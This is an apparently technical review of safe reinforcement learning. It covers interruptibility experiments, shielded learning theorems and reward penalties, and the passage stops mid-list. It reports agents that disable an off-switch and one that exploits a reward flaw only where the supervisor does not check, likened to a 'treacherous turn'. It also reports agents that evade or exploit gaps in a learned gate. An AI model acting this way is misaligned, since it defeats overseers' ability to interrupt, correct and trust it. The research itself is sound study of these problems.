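Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort. Completing earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and aborting earns −3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with aborting.

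They trained each learner 100 times for ten million steps, and each learner's 100 runs all ended in the same policy. The last column below follows from the rewards and the 10% chance, assuming no exploration.

| Learner | First choice | Proposal in simulation | Proposal in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
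| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

The learning rules explain these choices. Q-learning values exploiting in reality at 3. The supervisor's interventions don't lower this value, because the learner assigns the −3 to aborting, which it already values at −3. In its table, choosing reality is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and choosing simulation 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. It keeps choosing reality, even though that choice actually returns −2.6 on average.

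Empirical Sarsa has the same values for exploiting and aborting in reality, but it calculates the value of reaching reality from the executed action, which is aborting. Choosing reality is then worth 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6, and choosing simulation is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. It therefore chooses simulation, where there is no supervisor. In the 10% of cases where it lands in reality anyway, it still proposes to exploit the flaw.

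The supervisor wanted a policy that chooses reality and completes the task in both places, which would earn 1.8. The three table-based learners started with this policy because of how the code broke ties, then moved to policies that earned less. Evolution strategies needed far more training data but found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation that the supervisor checks and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until its supervisor trusts it with higher stakes.

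### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a collection of small test tasks for safety problems, includes two older environments. In both, the agent gets 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. In Off-Switch, its path leads through a corridor cell where an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the interruptions, but the designers don't want it to. In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky on the path is worth an extra 5, but after the agent drinks it, most of its actions are random. The designers want the agent to foresee this change and go around the flask.

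Langlois and Everitt ran their four learners on slightly altered versions, with a smaller whisky grid and drunken steps that tend to lead away from the goal.

| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Every learner gets one task right and the other wrong. In both tasks, the modified actions come after the decision that matters, so taking future modifications into account is enough, and Empirical Sarsa behaves like evolution strategies. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off-switch task is less solid than the table suggests, because individual runs alternated between behaviors during training. This probably happened because that environment required a fixed step size, which the convergence theorem doesn't allow.

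Leike and colleagues had run the original tasks with deep networks, which estimate values or policies instead of storing them in a table. They trained Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, and A2C with 20 random seeds each, discarding the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. Rainbow also drank the whisky, but learned to avoid it when they replaced its Q-learning update with a SARSA update.

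Leike and colleagues attributed this to the difference between off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the gate. The next action used in the update target is a better guide to whether a learner will ignore the gate or plan around it.

It also explains why the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three-step returns. They had switched off multi-step returns, a standard component of Rainbow, for this reason. A three-step target adds up three observed rewards before it uses a Q-value, so it includes the results of any actions substituted for the agent's own during those steps. A designer who turns on multi-step returns to speed up learning may therefore also change how the agent responds to its gate. It is uncertain how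 far these results extend to larger systems, because the grids had at most 10 by 10 cells and the networks had two hidden layers of 100 nodes.

### A changed action or a part of the environment

Rainbow ignored the off switch only after a small change to its code, which made the learner credit the action the agent took instead of the one it had proposed. If an interruption made the agent go up when it had proposed going left, the learner had to credit "up". Crediting "left" would have taught it that going left in that cell leads nowhere, which would have lowered the value it assigned to the whole corridor.

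Krasowski and colleagues write out what happens when the learner stores the proposed action. If π_r(ã|s) is the probability that the gate substitutes ã, the transition probabilities become

T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if the gate passes a, and

T_φ(s, a, s′) = Σ π_r(ã|s) T(s, ã, s′) if it blocks a.

These are the transitions of the filtered environment, so Q-learning now fully accounts for the gate, which it ignores when it credits the executed action. The same change occurs with the warehouse robot. If its log records rainy days as "carry boxes" with a reward of 0, the average reward for carrying boxes falls to 0.5, but if the log records them as "shut down" with a reward of 0, the value of carrying boxes stays at 1.

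A designer can use this to get both gridworld tasks right with a single algorithm, Q-learning. The agent will leave the off switch alone if the designer logs the interruption as a changed action, and it will avoid the whisky if the designer logs drunkenness as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that an intervention can be treated as part of the environment in this way only if it depends only on the state and what the policy does in that state. A gate that checks one proposed action at a time usually meets this condition, but the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight doesn't, because the intervention in reality depends on what the agent would do in simulation.

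### The cost of each kind of learner

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives a learner can have to avoid interventions. A learner with an adversarial state incentive prefers states in which the gate restricts it less. A learner with an adversarial policy incentive adjusts its policy so that the gate doesn't intervene at the current step. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither incentive, Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, and evolution strategies have both.

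The second incentive can be less harmful than the word "adversarial" suggests. It covers an agent that fakes good behaviour for a supervisor, but also one that stops proposing actions its gate would block, which is the first test of agreement. The gate determines which of these the agent learns. If the gate evaluates every proposed action by what it would do, the agent can avoid interventions only by proposing safe actions. If it relies on a sample of behaviour from elsewhere, the agent only needs to look safe in that sample. Similarly, an agent gains little by moving between states that the gate covers equally well, but it gains from any gap in the coverage. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent exploited such a gap in a learned gate by producing inputs that the gate evaluated incorrectly.

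A learner that ignores its gate doesn't look for such gaps. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices in Simulation-Oversight despite their low reward, because they keep trying to exploit the flaw openly, which reveals it to the supervisor. This argument is convincing for a prototype whose reward is still under suspicion, but weaker for a deployed robot, which would spend much of its time being stopped. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues remark in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal.

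Such a learner also proposes permitted actions only if they would be the best ones without the gate, so its training reward alone must make blocked actions worse choices than permitted ones. With such a reward, the policy is also safe to run without the gate. If the reward instead favors blocked actions, the agent keeps proposing them however often the gate stops them.

Kenton and colleagues also question the diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to identify the two incentives, arguing that such diagrams are reliable only if the mechanisms behind everything except the agent's decisions are fixed independently. A gate that engineers keep retraining on the agent's behaviour would break this condition. The objection does not affect the convergence proofs or the experiments, since neither relies on the diagrams.

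Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, counts Orseau and Armstrong's result among the formal arguments against the claim that shutting down an AI agent is hard. But the result covers only certain learning rules, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, the policy gradient algorithm REINFORCE, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the modification favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning settled on the best action and earned −0.46 on average, while evolution strategies worked around the modification and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54. Its behaviour matched none of the other learners', and Langlois and Everitt left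 the explanation to future work.

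## Using the same gate in training and in deployment

When Q-learning credits the proposed action, the agent treats its gate as part of the environment and plans around it. This suits a permanent gate, because the agent only has to do well with the gate in place. Oh and colleagues prove that such an agent can eventually do as well as any agent that never fails, as long as the gate is perfect and the designer uses the same one in training and in deployment. They are arguing against the common belief that a gate inevitably reduces performance.

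### States from which the agent can stay safe

They start with a function g(s) that measures how far a state is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The failure set is

F = {s : g(s) < 0},

and the agent must stay out of it at every step with a probability of exactly 1. The more common constrained formulation only limits the expected cost over a run, so it tolerates a catastrophe if it is rare enough.

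An agent can be outside F and still be unable to avoid entering it. One of the test systems in *FAITH* is a point that moves along a line and must keep its position between −1 and 1. Its acceleration is at most 1 in either direction, so at speed v it needs a distance of at least v²/2 to stop. If it is moving outward at speed 1, full braking from 0.5 stops it exactly at the limit, but from 0.6 it will reach 1.1 even with full braking.

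Oh and colleagues therefore look for sets of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever. The largest such set outside F is Ω*. For the moving point, it contains every combination of position and speed from which the point can still stop in time. No policy can guarantee that an agent starting outside Ω* will avoid failure. If one could, Ω* together with the states the agent might visit would form a larger set with the same property, but Ω* is already the largest.

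An action is safe if it can only lead to states in Ω*:

A_safe(s) = {a : every s′ with P(s′|s, a) > 0 is in Ω*}.

In these terms, the perfect gate φ from the first section meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already in A_safe(s).

The filtered environment is the MDP (Ω*, A, P_φ, r_φ, γ), with transition probabilities P(s′|s, φ(s, a)) and rewards r(s, φ(s, a)).

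### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes three claims:

1. Safe learning: the agent stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever policies the algorithm tries along the way.
2. Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
3. Optimality: if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the same policy with the same gate is within ε of the best return that any safe policy can earn in the original environment.

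The first claim follows from the gate's first condition, since an agent that starts in Ω* only executes actions that keep it there. The second claim holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary MDP.

For the third claim, compare two equations. The best return of any safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }, with a in A_safe(s),

and the best return in the filtered environment satisfies

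V(s) = max { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }, with a in A,

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe action set. The first condition rules out any unsafe output, and the second ensures that the agent can get any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima are therefore over the same executed actions. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, an equation of this kind has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal in every state of Ω*.

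The same argument works in terms of policies. The gate leaves every safe policy unchanged, so a safe policy earns the same return in the filtered environment. The gate also turns any unsafe policy into a safe one. The best possible return is therefore the same in both environments.

The learned policy keeps its return in deployment because the same gate turns each proposal into the same executed action as in training, so the rewards and next states have the same probabilities. A policy within ε of the best return in training is therefore within ε of the best safe return in deployment. This argument would fail if deployment used a different gate.

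Nothing in the proof depends on how the gate chooses its substitutes. Braking, projection and a backup controller all lead to the same best return, provided that they are safe. The choice does affect which proposals an optimal policy may make, because a blocked proposal has the same value as its substitute:

Q_φ(s, a) = Q_safe(s, φ(s, a)).

An optimal policy can therefore propose a blocked action only where the substitute is a best safe action. If the fallback is an emergency stop, this happens only in states where stopping is best. With projection it can happen often, since the best safe action may well be at the edge of the safe action set. An optimal policy with accurate values thus passes the second and third tests of agreement, but it can still fail the first.

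### Values for proposed actions

Oh and colleagues' replay buffer stores (s, a, r, s′), where a is the proposed action, so the gate's interventions count as environment transitions. The theorem is therefore consistent with Langlois and Everitt's finding that Q-learning ignores modifications of its actions.

Storing proposals also makes exploration easier, since the learner can try a blocked action just by proposing it. An ε-greedy rule ensures that it proposes blocked actions in any state it keeps visiting.

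### What the assumptions require

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that a perfect gate exists and the designer can build it. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method for computing Ω* does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while the observations in their own experiments have 40 and 72 dimensions.

A perfect gate can also be too strict to be useful in a noisy environment. In the three-route example, the road has a crash probability of 0.001, so a perfect gate would block it and leave only waiting, which is worth 1. If every action carried some risk of a crash, however small, Ω* would be empty and the theorem would not apply. The theorem is better suited to disturbances with known limits, such as wind that never exceeds a certain speed. The argument about the two maxima still holds for a gate that tolerates some risk. But the comparison is with policies that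 use only the actions this gate passes, and some of those policies can fail.

The gate must also stay the same over time. If engineers update it while the agent is learning, the same proposal can lead to different results before and after the update, and the convergence claim no longer holds.

Training must start inside Ω*, because no gate can guarantee safety outside it. The definition of a perfect gate also does not specify what the gate should do outside Ω*, and a robot can easily end up there if someone pushes it.

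Bounded rewards keep returns finite. If every reward has magnitude at most R, every return has magnitude at most R/(1 − γ), which is 100R when γ = 0.99. The convergence claim also requires a fixed reward function. *Turning Safety into Competence* adds a bonus for good walking early in training and begins phasing it out after 1,000 of 5,000 iterations, so the claim could apply only once the bonus stops changing.

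Even if all these assumptions hold, the third claim applies only to a policy that is already close to the best in the filtered environment, and the algorithm still has to find one. Action aliasing can prevent this, as it did on the quadrotor that Markgraf and colleagues used. The convergence claim does not help in such cases, because it only carries over guarantees the algorithm already had, and algorithms that use deep networks usually have none.

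### Strict gates and leaky gates

If a gate blocks some safe actions but never passes an unsafe one, the maximum in the proof is over a smaller set. The best attainable return then falls or stays the same, and no amount of training will recover any loss.

If a gate passes some unsafe actions, the learner has more actions to choose from, so the best achievable return may rise, but the agent can now fail. The reward in this set-up needs no safety term because the gate is supposed to ensure safety, so nothing discourages the learner from taking an unsafe action that the gate passes if it increases the return. Suppose the gate in the three-route example passed the shortcut by mistake, and the reward had no crash penalty. The learner would compare 10 for the shortcut with 6 for the best alternative, take the shortcut every time and crash in 2% of episodes.

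The moving point in *FAITH* shows both kinds of error. Its reward is highest at positions 2 and −2, which are outside the limits, so the best safe behaviour is to move to a limit and stay there. One gate used the true stopping distance. Two others used a simplified model in which the point can change its speed instantly, but differed in how fast they let it approach the limit. The learner for each gate was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

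| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, derived analytically | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO with the exact gate | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO with the simplified gate, slow approach | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO with the simplified gate, fast approach | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact gate, PPO came within 0.03 of the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. The slow-approach gate lowered the return by about 22 points, or 10%, and still allowed a few failures. It was too strict in most states and too lenient in a few because its model mispredicted how the point moves. With the fast-approach gate, the agent earned 32 points more than the best safe controller but broke the limit in every episode.

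### The car experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must stay inside a square wall.

They compared two gates, both based on a pretrained fallback policy and safety estimate. The value-based gate passes an action if the learned estimate rates it as safe. The rollout-based gate simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and passes the action only if the car safely comes to a near stop. A stopped car can remain safe indefinitely, so this check is reliable even with a poor fallback policy, provided that the simulation is accurate. However, it may block an action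 from which a better fallback could have recovered.

The gated agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. One baseline was SAC without a gate, where a violation ended the episode and cut off further reward. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations. Each method ran with five random seeds and a budget of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

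Agents with the rollout-based gate had no violations on either task. Agents with the value-based gate had some, because its neural network made errors, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and ungated SAC had the most on Circle. The value-based gate also benefited from tuning, since Oh and colleagues tried several safety margins and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations.

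The counts cover only task-policy training. The fallback policy and safety estimate took another two million simulated steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. A learner without a model of the car presumably has to fail many times to learn which situations lead to failure. This is harmless in a simulator, but it means the zero-violation result does not show how to train the whole system safely on a real car.

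Returns on Goal were similar for both gates and ungated SAC. CPO was well behind within the budget but caught up after longer training. On Circle, the agents with the rollout-based gate had clearly higher returns than all the others, including CPO after its longer training.

The gate must have raised the return on Circle by making a good policy easier to find, because ungated SAC was free to learn the same safe policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed pushes an ungated learner into the wall, while the gate limits a gated learner's experience to useful driving. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the gate has less effect.

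These experiments are good evidence that a gate need not lower returns compared with common alternatives. They are a weaker test of the theorem than the moving point, because the best safe return is known for the moving point but not for either of these tasks.

### Learning the gate and the policy together

*FAITH* trains a gate that needs no model of the robot. A safety critic Q_h(s, a) estimates the worst harm that will occur after action a if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. A second network is the gate, which takes the proposed action a and outputs the executed action ā. Its training loss is

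‖ā − a‖² + λ max(0, Q_h(s, ā) + δ).

The first term keeps corrections small. The second penalizes executed actions whose predicted harm exceeds −δ, where δ is a safety margin and λ sets the weight of safety. PPO trains the task policy through this gate using only the task reward. The gate stays fixed during each policy update but changes between updates.

*FAITH* restates Oh and colleagues' theorem as a lemma for a perfect gate. *FAITH* acknowledges that the lemma does not cover the deployed controller, because the safety critic discounts future harm, λ is finite, and all the networks make errors.

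In practice, the method scored −220.64 on the moving point, close to the best safe controller's −219.37, with no violations from states where safety was possible. Training a new policy through a frozen copy of the finished gate gave −221.09 and 99.98% safe episodes. This suggests that changing the gate during training did little harm here, even though it violates an assumption of the theorem.

Training through the gate improved both return and safety. Without it, the return on the moving point fell to −230.45 and only 97.52% of episodes were safe. On a car task similar to Circle, the return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.44%. These figures are averages over three seeds, and the evaluation used the safest of three late checkpoints from each run, so the safety rates are probably somewhat too high.

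The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to follow walking commands and keep out of areas that stood for people. With the gate, it stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, failing about twice. Its return was 2,365, compared with 2,428 for a policy without a gate, which was safe in only 80.37% of runs. Because the best possible return for a safe policy is unknown, the 3% difference could be unavoidable or could result from the gate blocking safe actions.

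In another task, a push at the start could leave the humanoid in a state from which it had no safe way out. The gate's loss still works there because, when every action has too much predicted harm, the second term is active everywhere and moves the gate's choice towards the least harmful action. If training finds the true minimum of the loss, the predicted harm of the chosen action exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. For the moving point, D is 2, so λ = 100 would limit the excess to 0.04.

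The humanoid learned to respond to a strong push by giving up its balance and falling away from the protected area. It was safe in 85.45% of runs, compared with 84.52% for the safest gate based on a simplified model. With 4,096 runs, a difference this small could be due to chance. Its return was lower (80.0 against 115.5) because it often gave up its balance.

### Gates computed from an exact model

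*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* computes the risk of every action from a complete model of a small grid world, which avoids learning errors in the gate. It compares PPO with and without a gate, averaging five runs per condition. The gated agents use masking, which corresponds to the first of the two equations in the proof, so the best return is the same as with replacement.

In one grid, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and has a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling into the lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the gated agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. Since the gate's risk values are exact, the remaining violations are consistent with the risk the thresholds allow.

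The ungated agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. This may partly be rational given the reward. With γ = 0.99, for example, a path five steps shorter makes the goal worth about 5% more, enough to justify a 2% chance of falling into the lava.

In the other grid, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for being caught, and -0.01 for each step. The gate's threshold was zero, so it allowed no risk of capture. The gated agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while the ungated agent kept getting caught and received little reward. As on Circle, the ungated agent could have used the same routes but failed to learn them. The gate was probably stricter than necessary, because it guarded against the opponent's worst possible move at every step, whereas the actual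 opponent followed a fixed patrol route.

### Two agents with gates

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to games between two robots. An action now counts as safe only if it keeps the robot in its largest safe set whatever the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching to another policy. If both players have perfect gates, a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies. As in the single-agent proof, any better safe policy would pass through the gate unchanged, so the player could already have used it in the filtered game.

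The guarantee does not cover an opponent that takes unsafe actions. The evaluation tested this case with ungated opponents in a simulated game where two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. The gated policies won 76.5% of their games. The strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games against them than it lost, while for the other methods this margin was 54 to 75 points.

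The gated robots avoided violations in 90.0% of episodes. A perfect gate would have prevented every violation, but theirs was a learned approximation. The paper leaves open how far the approximation's errors can move the learned policies from an equilibrium.

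## Penalties for risk and for being blocked

Oh and colleagues rely on the gate for safety, so the agents in their theorem learn from the task reward alone and may keep proposing actions that the gate blocks. A designer who wants the proposals themselves to be safe can add a risk penalty or an intervention penalty to the reward. If the penalty is too small, the agent keeps proposing blocked actions, and if it is too large, the agent can become overly cautious.

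### The size of the crash penalty

In the three-route example, the penalty for a crash was 500. If the penalty is L instead, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.02L, the road 6 − 0.001L, and waiting 1.

| Crash cost L | Shortcut | Road | Waiting | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5.9 | 1 | shortcut |
| 500 | 0 | 5.5 | 1 | road |
| 10,000 | −190 | −4 | 1 | waiting |

The road is the best option when L is between about 211, where 0.019L reaches 4, and 5,000. If L is lower, the agent proposes the blocked shortcut. If L is higher, the agent waits even though the gate would let it take the road.

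The range depends on the rewards, which the gate does not use. If the shortcut's reward were 50, L would have to be above 2,316. If it were 101, the lower end would reach 5,000, where all three routes are worth exactly 1, so at 101 or more no value of L makes the road the unique best choice. In a longer task, a tempting but blocked action may be worth 10 in one state and 200 in another, and a single L has to work for both.

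### Adjusting the penalty during training

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit d on the expected cost. The usual method, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe, combines the return J(π) and the expected cost J_c(π) in a Lagrangian:

J(π) + λ(d − J_c(π)).

For a fixed λ, maximising this expression is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier λ by

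λ ← λ + η(J_c(π) − d),

where η is a step size and λ never drops below zero. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is under it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the "price" of violating the constraint.

In the three-route example, the cost is the crash probability, and d can be set to the gate's threshold, 0.01. With λ = 0, the agent takes the shortcut, whose risk of 0.02 exceeds d, so λ rises. Once λ passes 211, the agent switches to the road, whose risk is only 0.001, and λ falls again. The multiplier ends up oscillating around 211 as the agent switches between the two routes.

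The best policy within this limit takes the shortcut 47% of the time and the road 53% of the time. Its average crash probability is 0.01, and it earns 7.9, compared with 6 on the road alone. This policy still proposes a blocked action almost half the time, because the constraint limits the average crash probability over all choices, while the gate applies the same threshold to each action.

Lowering d to 0.001 would make the road the best choice, but only if the shortcut's reward is less than 101. If that reward were 150, an agent could take the shortcut 5% of the time and wait otherwise. Its average risk would also be 0.001, and its average reward would be 8.45.

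The right multiplier is also not enough to identify the right policy. At λ = 210.5, the shortcut and the road both have a penalised reward of about 5.8, so every mixture of them is optimal, including taking the shortcut every time. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) construct a similar case in *Safe Value Functions*. Their agent can stay safe for no reward or fail for a reward, and the constraint allows it to fail 10% of the time. At the correct penalty, the two choices tie, so every policy from never failing to always failing is optimal for the penalised problem. They conclude that penalties alone are "ill-suited" to tasks that allow some risk.

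### When a large penalty does no harm

Choosing a penalty is simpler if the agent can avoid failure with certainty. Massiani and colleagues prove, for deterministic systems in which failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable, that any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal policy safe, with as much reward as any safe policy can get. Raising the penalty further doesn't change this, because the best safe policy never fails and so never incurs it. If the road in the example had no crash risk, any L above 200 would work. The upper limit of 5,000 exists only because the road itself carries an expected penalty of 0.001L.

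The threshold depends on how long a failure takes to arrive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as permanent, with a reward of −C at every step from then on, and asks how large C must be for safe actions to have higher values than unsafe ones. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward per step. If an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps and the agent earns at most r_max per step until then, the safe action has the higher value when

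C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty C must exceed 0.69 if failure takes up to 5 steps, but 193 if it takes up to 50. Massiani and colleagues' threshold also grows exponentially with the time to failure. A gate that predicts far enough ahead avoids this problem because it blocks the action that makes failure unavoidable, without discounting the failure.

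These results concern optimal policies, but a large penalty can make an optimal policy harder to find. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. *ROSARL* (2023) varied the penalty for entering lava in a grid world from 0 to −5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, while large ones slowed learning. The paper's algorithm, which estimates a suitable penalty during training, settled on a larger one when the agent was more likely to slip.

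*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also compared fixed penalty weights in a grid world. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 worked well, but a weight of 0.001 gave almost the same result as no penalty, so the paper's algorithm adjusts the weight during training. Although a wide range of weights worked in that grid world, the three-route example shows that changing the rewards can leave no weight that works.

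### Penalising interventions

An intervention penalty doesn't require an estimate of how costly a crash would be. With a proposed and ā executed, its constant and squared forms are

r − k whenever ā differs from a, and

r − α‖a − ā‖².

With a motor limit of 3, the constant penalty is k for a command of either 3.1 or 5, while the squared penalty is 0.01α for the first and 4α for the second. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prefer the squared form, arguing that the size of the correction measures how unsafe the proposal was. This is only approximately true, since a slight steering correction at high speed may prevent a serious crash. But the squared form clearly helps learning, because the penalty shrinks as proposals get closer to the safe action set, which reduces action aliasing.

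If the gate is exact, neither form of penalty changes the best attainable return, whatever the size of k or α. For any policy, a modified version can propose the replacement φ(s, a) wherever the original would propose a blocked action a. The gate passes the replacement unchanged because it is safe, so the agent executes the same actions and collects the same task reward as before, but incurs no penalties. If the gate picks its replacement at random, the modified policy can draw from the same distribution.

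The penalty only breaks the tie between a blocked action and the action that replaces it. Earlier, a learner that credited the proposed action assigned a value of 5.5 to both the road and the blocked shortcut, because the gate replaced the shortcut with the road. With a penalty of k = 1, the shortcut's value falls to 4.5 and the road becomes the only best proposal. Even k = 0.1 would be enough in principle, although a learner with noisy estimates may need a larger k. The optimal policy then proposes only permitted actions and gives up no reward.

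### False blocks

This argument assumes that the agent can propose the replacement exactly when the gate would otherwise intervene. The agent can't do this if the interventions depend on something it doesn't observe, such as noise in the gate's sensors.

Suppose the gate falsely blocks the road 10% of the time and makes the agent wait. With the original crash penalty of 500, proposing the road is then worth

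0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.1k = 5.05 − 0.1k.

Waiting is worth 1, so it becomes the better choice when k exceeds 40.5. An agent with a larger penalty gives up 4.05 of the 5.05 it could have earned. If the gate blocked the road half the time, any penalty above 4.5 would make waiting the better choice. If the gate always falsely blocks the road in a given state, the agent loses nothing more by proposing to wait there, because it could never have taken the road.

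Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give a general bound on this loss. Their gate blocks a proposal if it is riskier than the backup policy's action by more than a set margin. The backup policy then brings the agent to safety, but the training data show the episode ending at the blocked proposal with a penalty of b. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learned policy is within ε of the best return in this modified task, then, once the gate is off,

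lost return ≤ (b + 1/(1 − γ))P + ε, and

added failure probability ≤ ε/b.

P is a discounted measure of how likely the best policy is to trigger the gate. If that policy is safe, every block it triggers is a false block. The second bound is relative to the failure probability with the gate on.

Raising the penalty b lowers the bound on added failures but raises the bound on lost return. With γ = 0.99, P = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, raising b from 1 to 100 lowers the first bound from 5% to 0.05% and roughly doubles the second, from 1.06 to 2.05. Judged by these bounds alone, a large penalty seems worthwhile, but it may also make it harder for the learner to get within the same ε.

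Wagener and colleagues also prove that any positive b keeps every optimal policy from triggering the gate, as long as the gate permits at least one action in each state. Without this condition, an agent may accept the penalty to get earlier rewards. For example, an agent might earn 1 for entering a corridor where, T steps later, the gate blocks every action. Entering is worthwhile if 1 − γᵀb is positive. With γ = 0.99 and a corridor of 500 steps, b would have to exceed 152 to keep the agent out.

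In one experiment by Wagener and colleagues, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. A gate that predicted only the next step prevented all violations during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the gate. The researchers attribute the unsafe behavior to states in which the gate probably left no permitted action. Policies trained with a gate that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

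### Exploration near the boundary

An agent can also trigger the penalty by exploring. Many algorithms for continuous actions draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean the policy sets. If the best action lies at the edge of the safe action set, about half of the draws centered on it fall outside the set.

Suppose the motor's reward equals the executed command, so the best permitted command is 3, and the agent explores with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without a penalty, the average proposed command keeps rising because the gate turns every command above 3 into 3. With a squared penalty and α = 1, the best average is just above 3. With α = 10, it is about 2.5, and the gate still corrects 16% of the proposed commands. If the designer then switches off exploration, the agent executes 2.5 every time, and its reward is 17% below the maximum.

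The penalty does not permanently rule out the best action, since the best average moves back to 3 as the exploration noise shrinks to zero. But an algorithm that keeps its noise, or stops learning before the noise has faded, can leave the agent too far from the boundary. This may partly explain why penalties helped less in Markgraf and colleagues' obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. In that task, A2C did slightly worse with every remedy they tried than without any.

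### Potential-based shaping

The neutral shaping term from the first section, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), avoids these side effects. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who call Φ the potential, proved that this term never changes which action is best. They also showed that no other form of F guarantees this for every task.

A potential can penalise an agent for entering a dangerous area, but later shaping rewards cancel the penalty once the agent leaves. Let Φ be −10 at the edge of a cliff and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Stepping to the edge adds −9, and stepping away again adds 10. The discounted total from the first step is −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Falling also adds 10 if it ends the episode in a state with potential 0. The potential may guide early exploration away from the cliff, but it can't make an optimal agent avoid a fall that the task reward favours.

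Penalties on actions are different because the agent never recovers the reward they subtract. Two actions in the same state can receive different penalties, which may reverse their ranking. Making Φ depend on the action as well doesn't solve this, because each action's value would then shift by a different amount.

An intervention penalty under an exact gate still preserves the best return, but does so because the agent can avoid every penalty without giving up any reward. Whether it can do this depends on the gate and the task, so changing the gate can remove the guarantee.

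### A drone trained with and without its gate

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested intervention penalties on a Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor. They measured chattering, in which the gate repeatedly blocks attempts to cross a limit, by how quickly the control inputs changed during a flight. Lower values mean smoother flying.

They made three changes to the training of a PPO controller:
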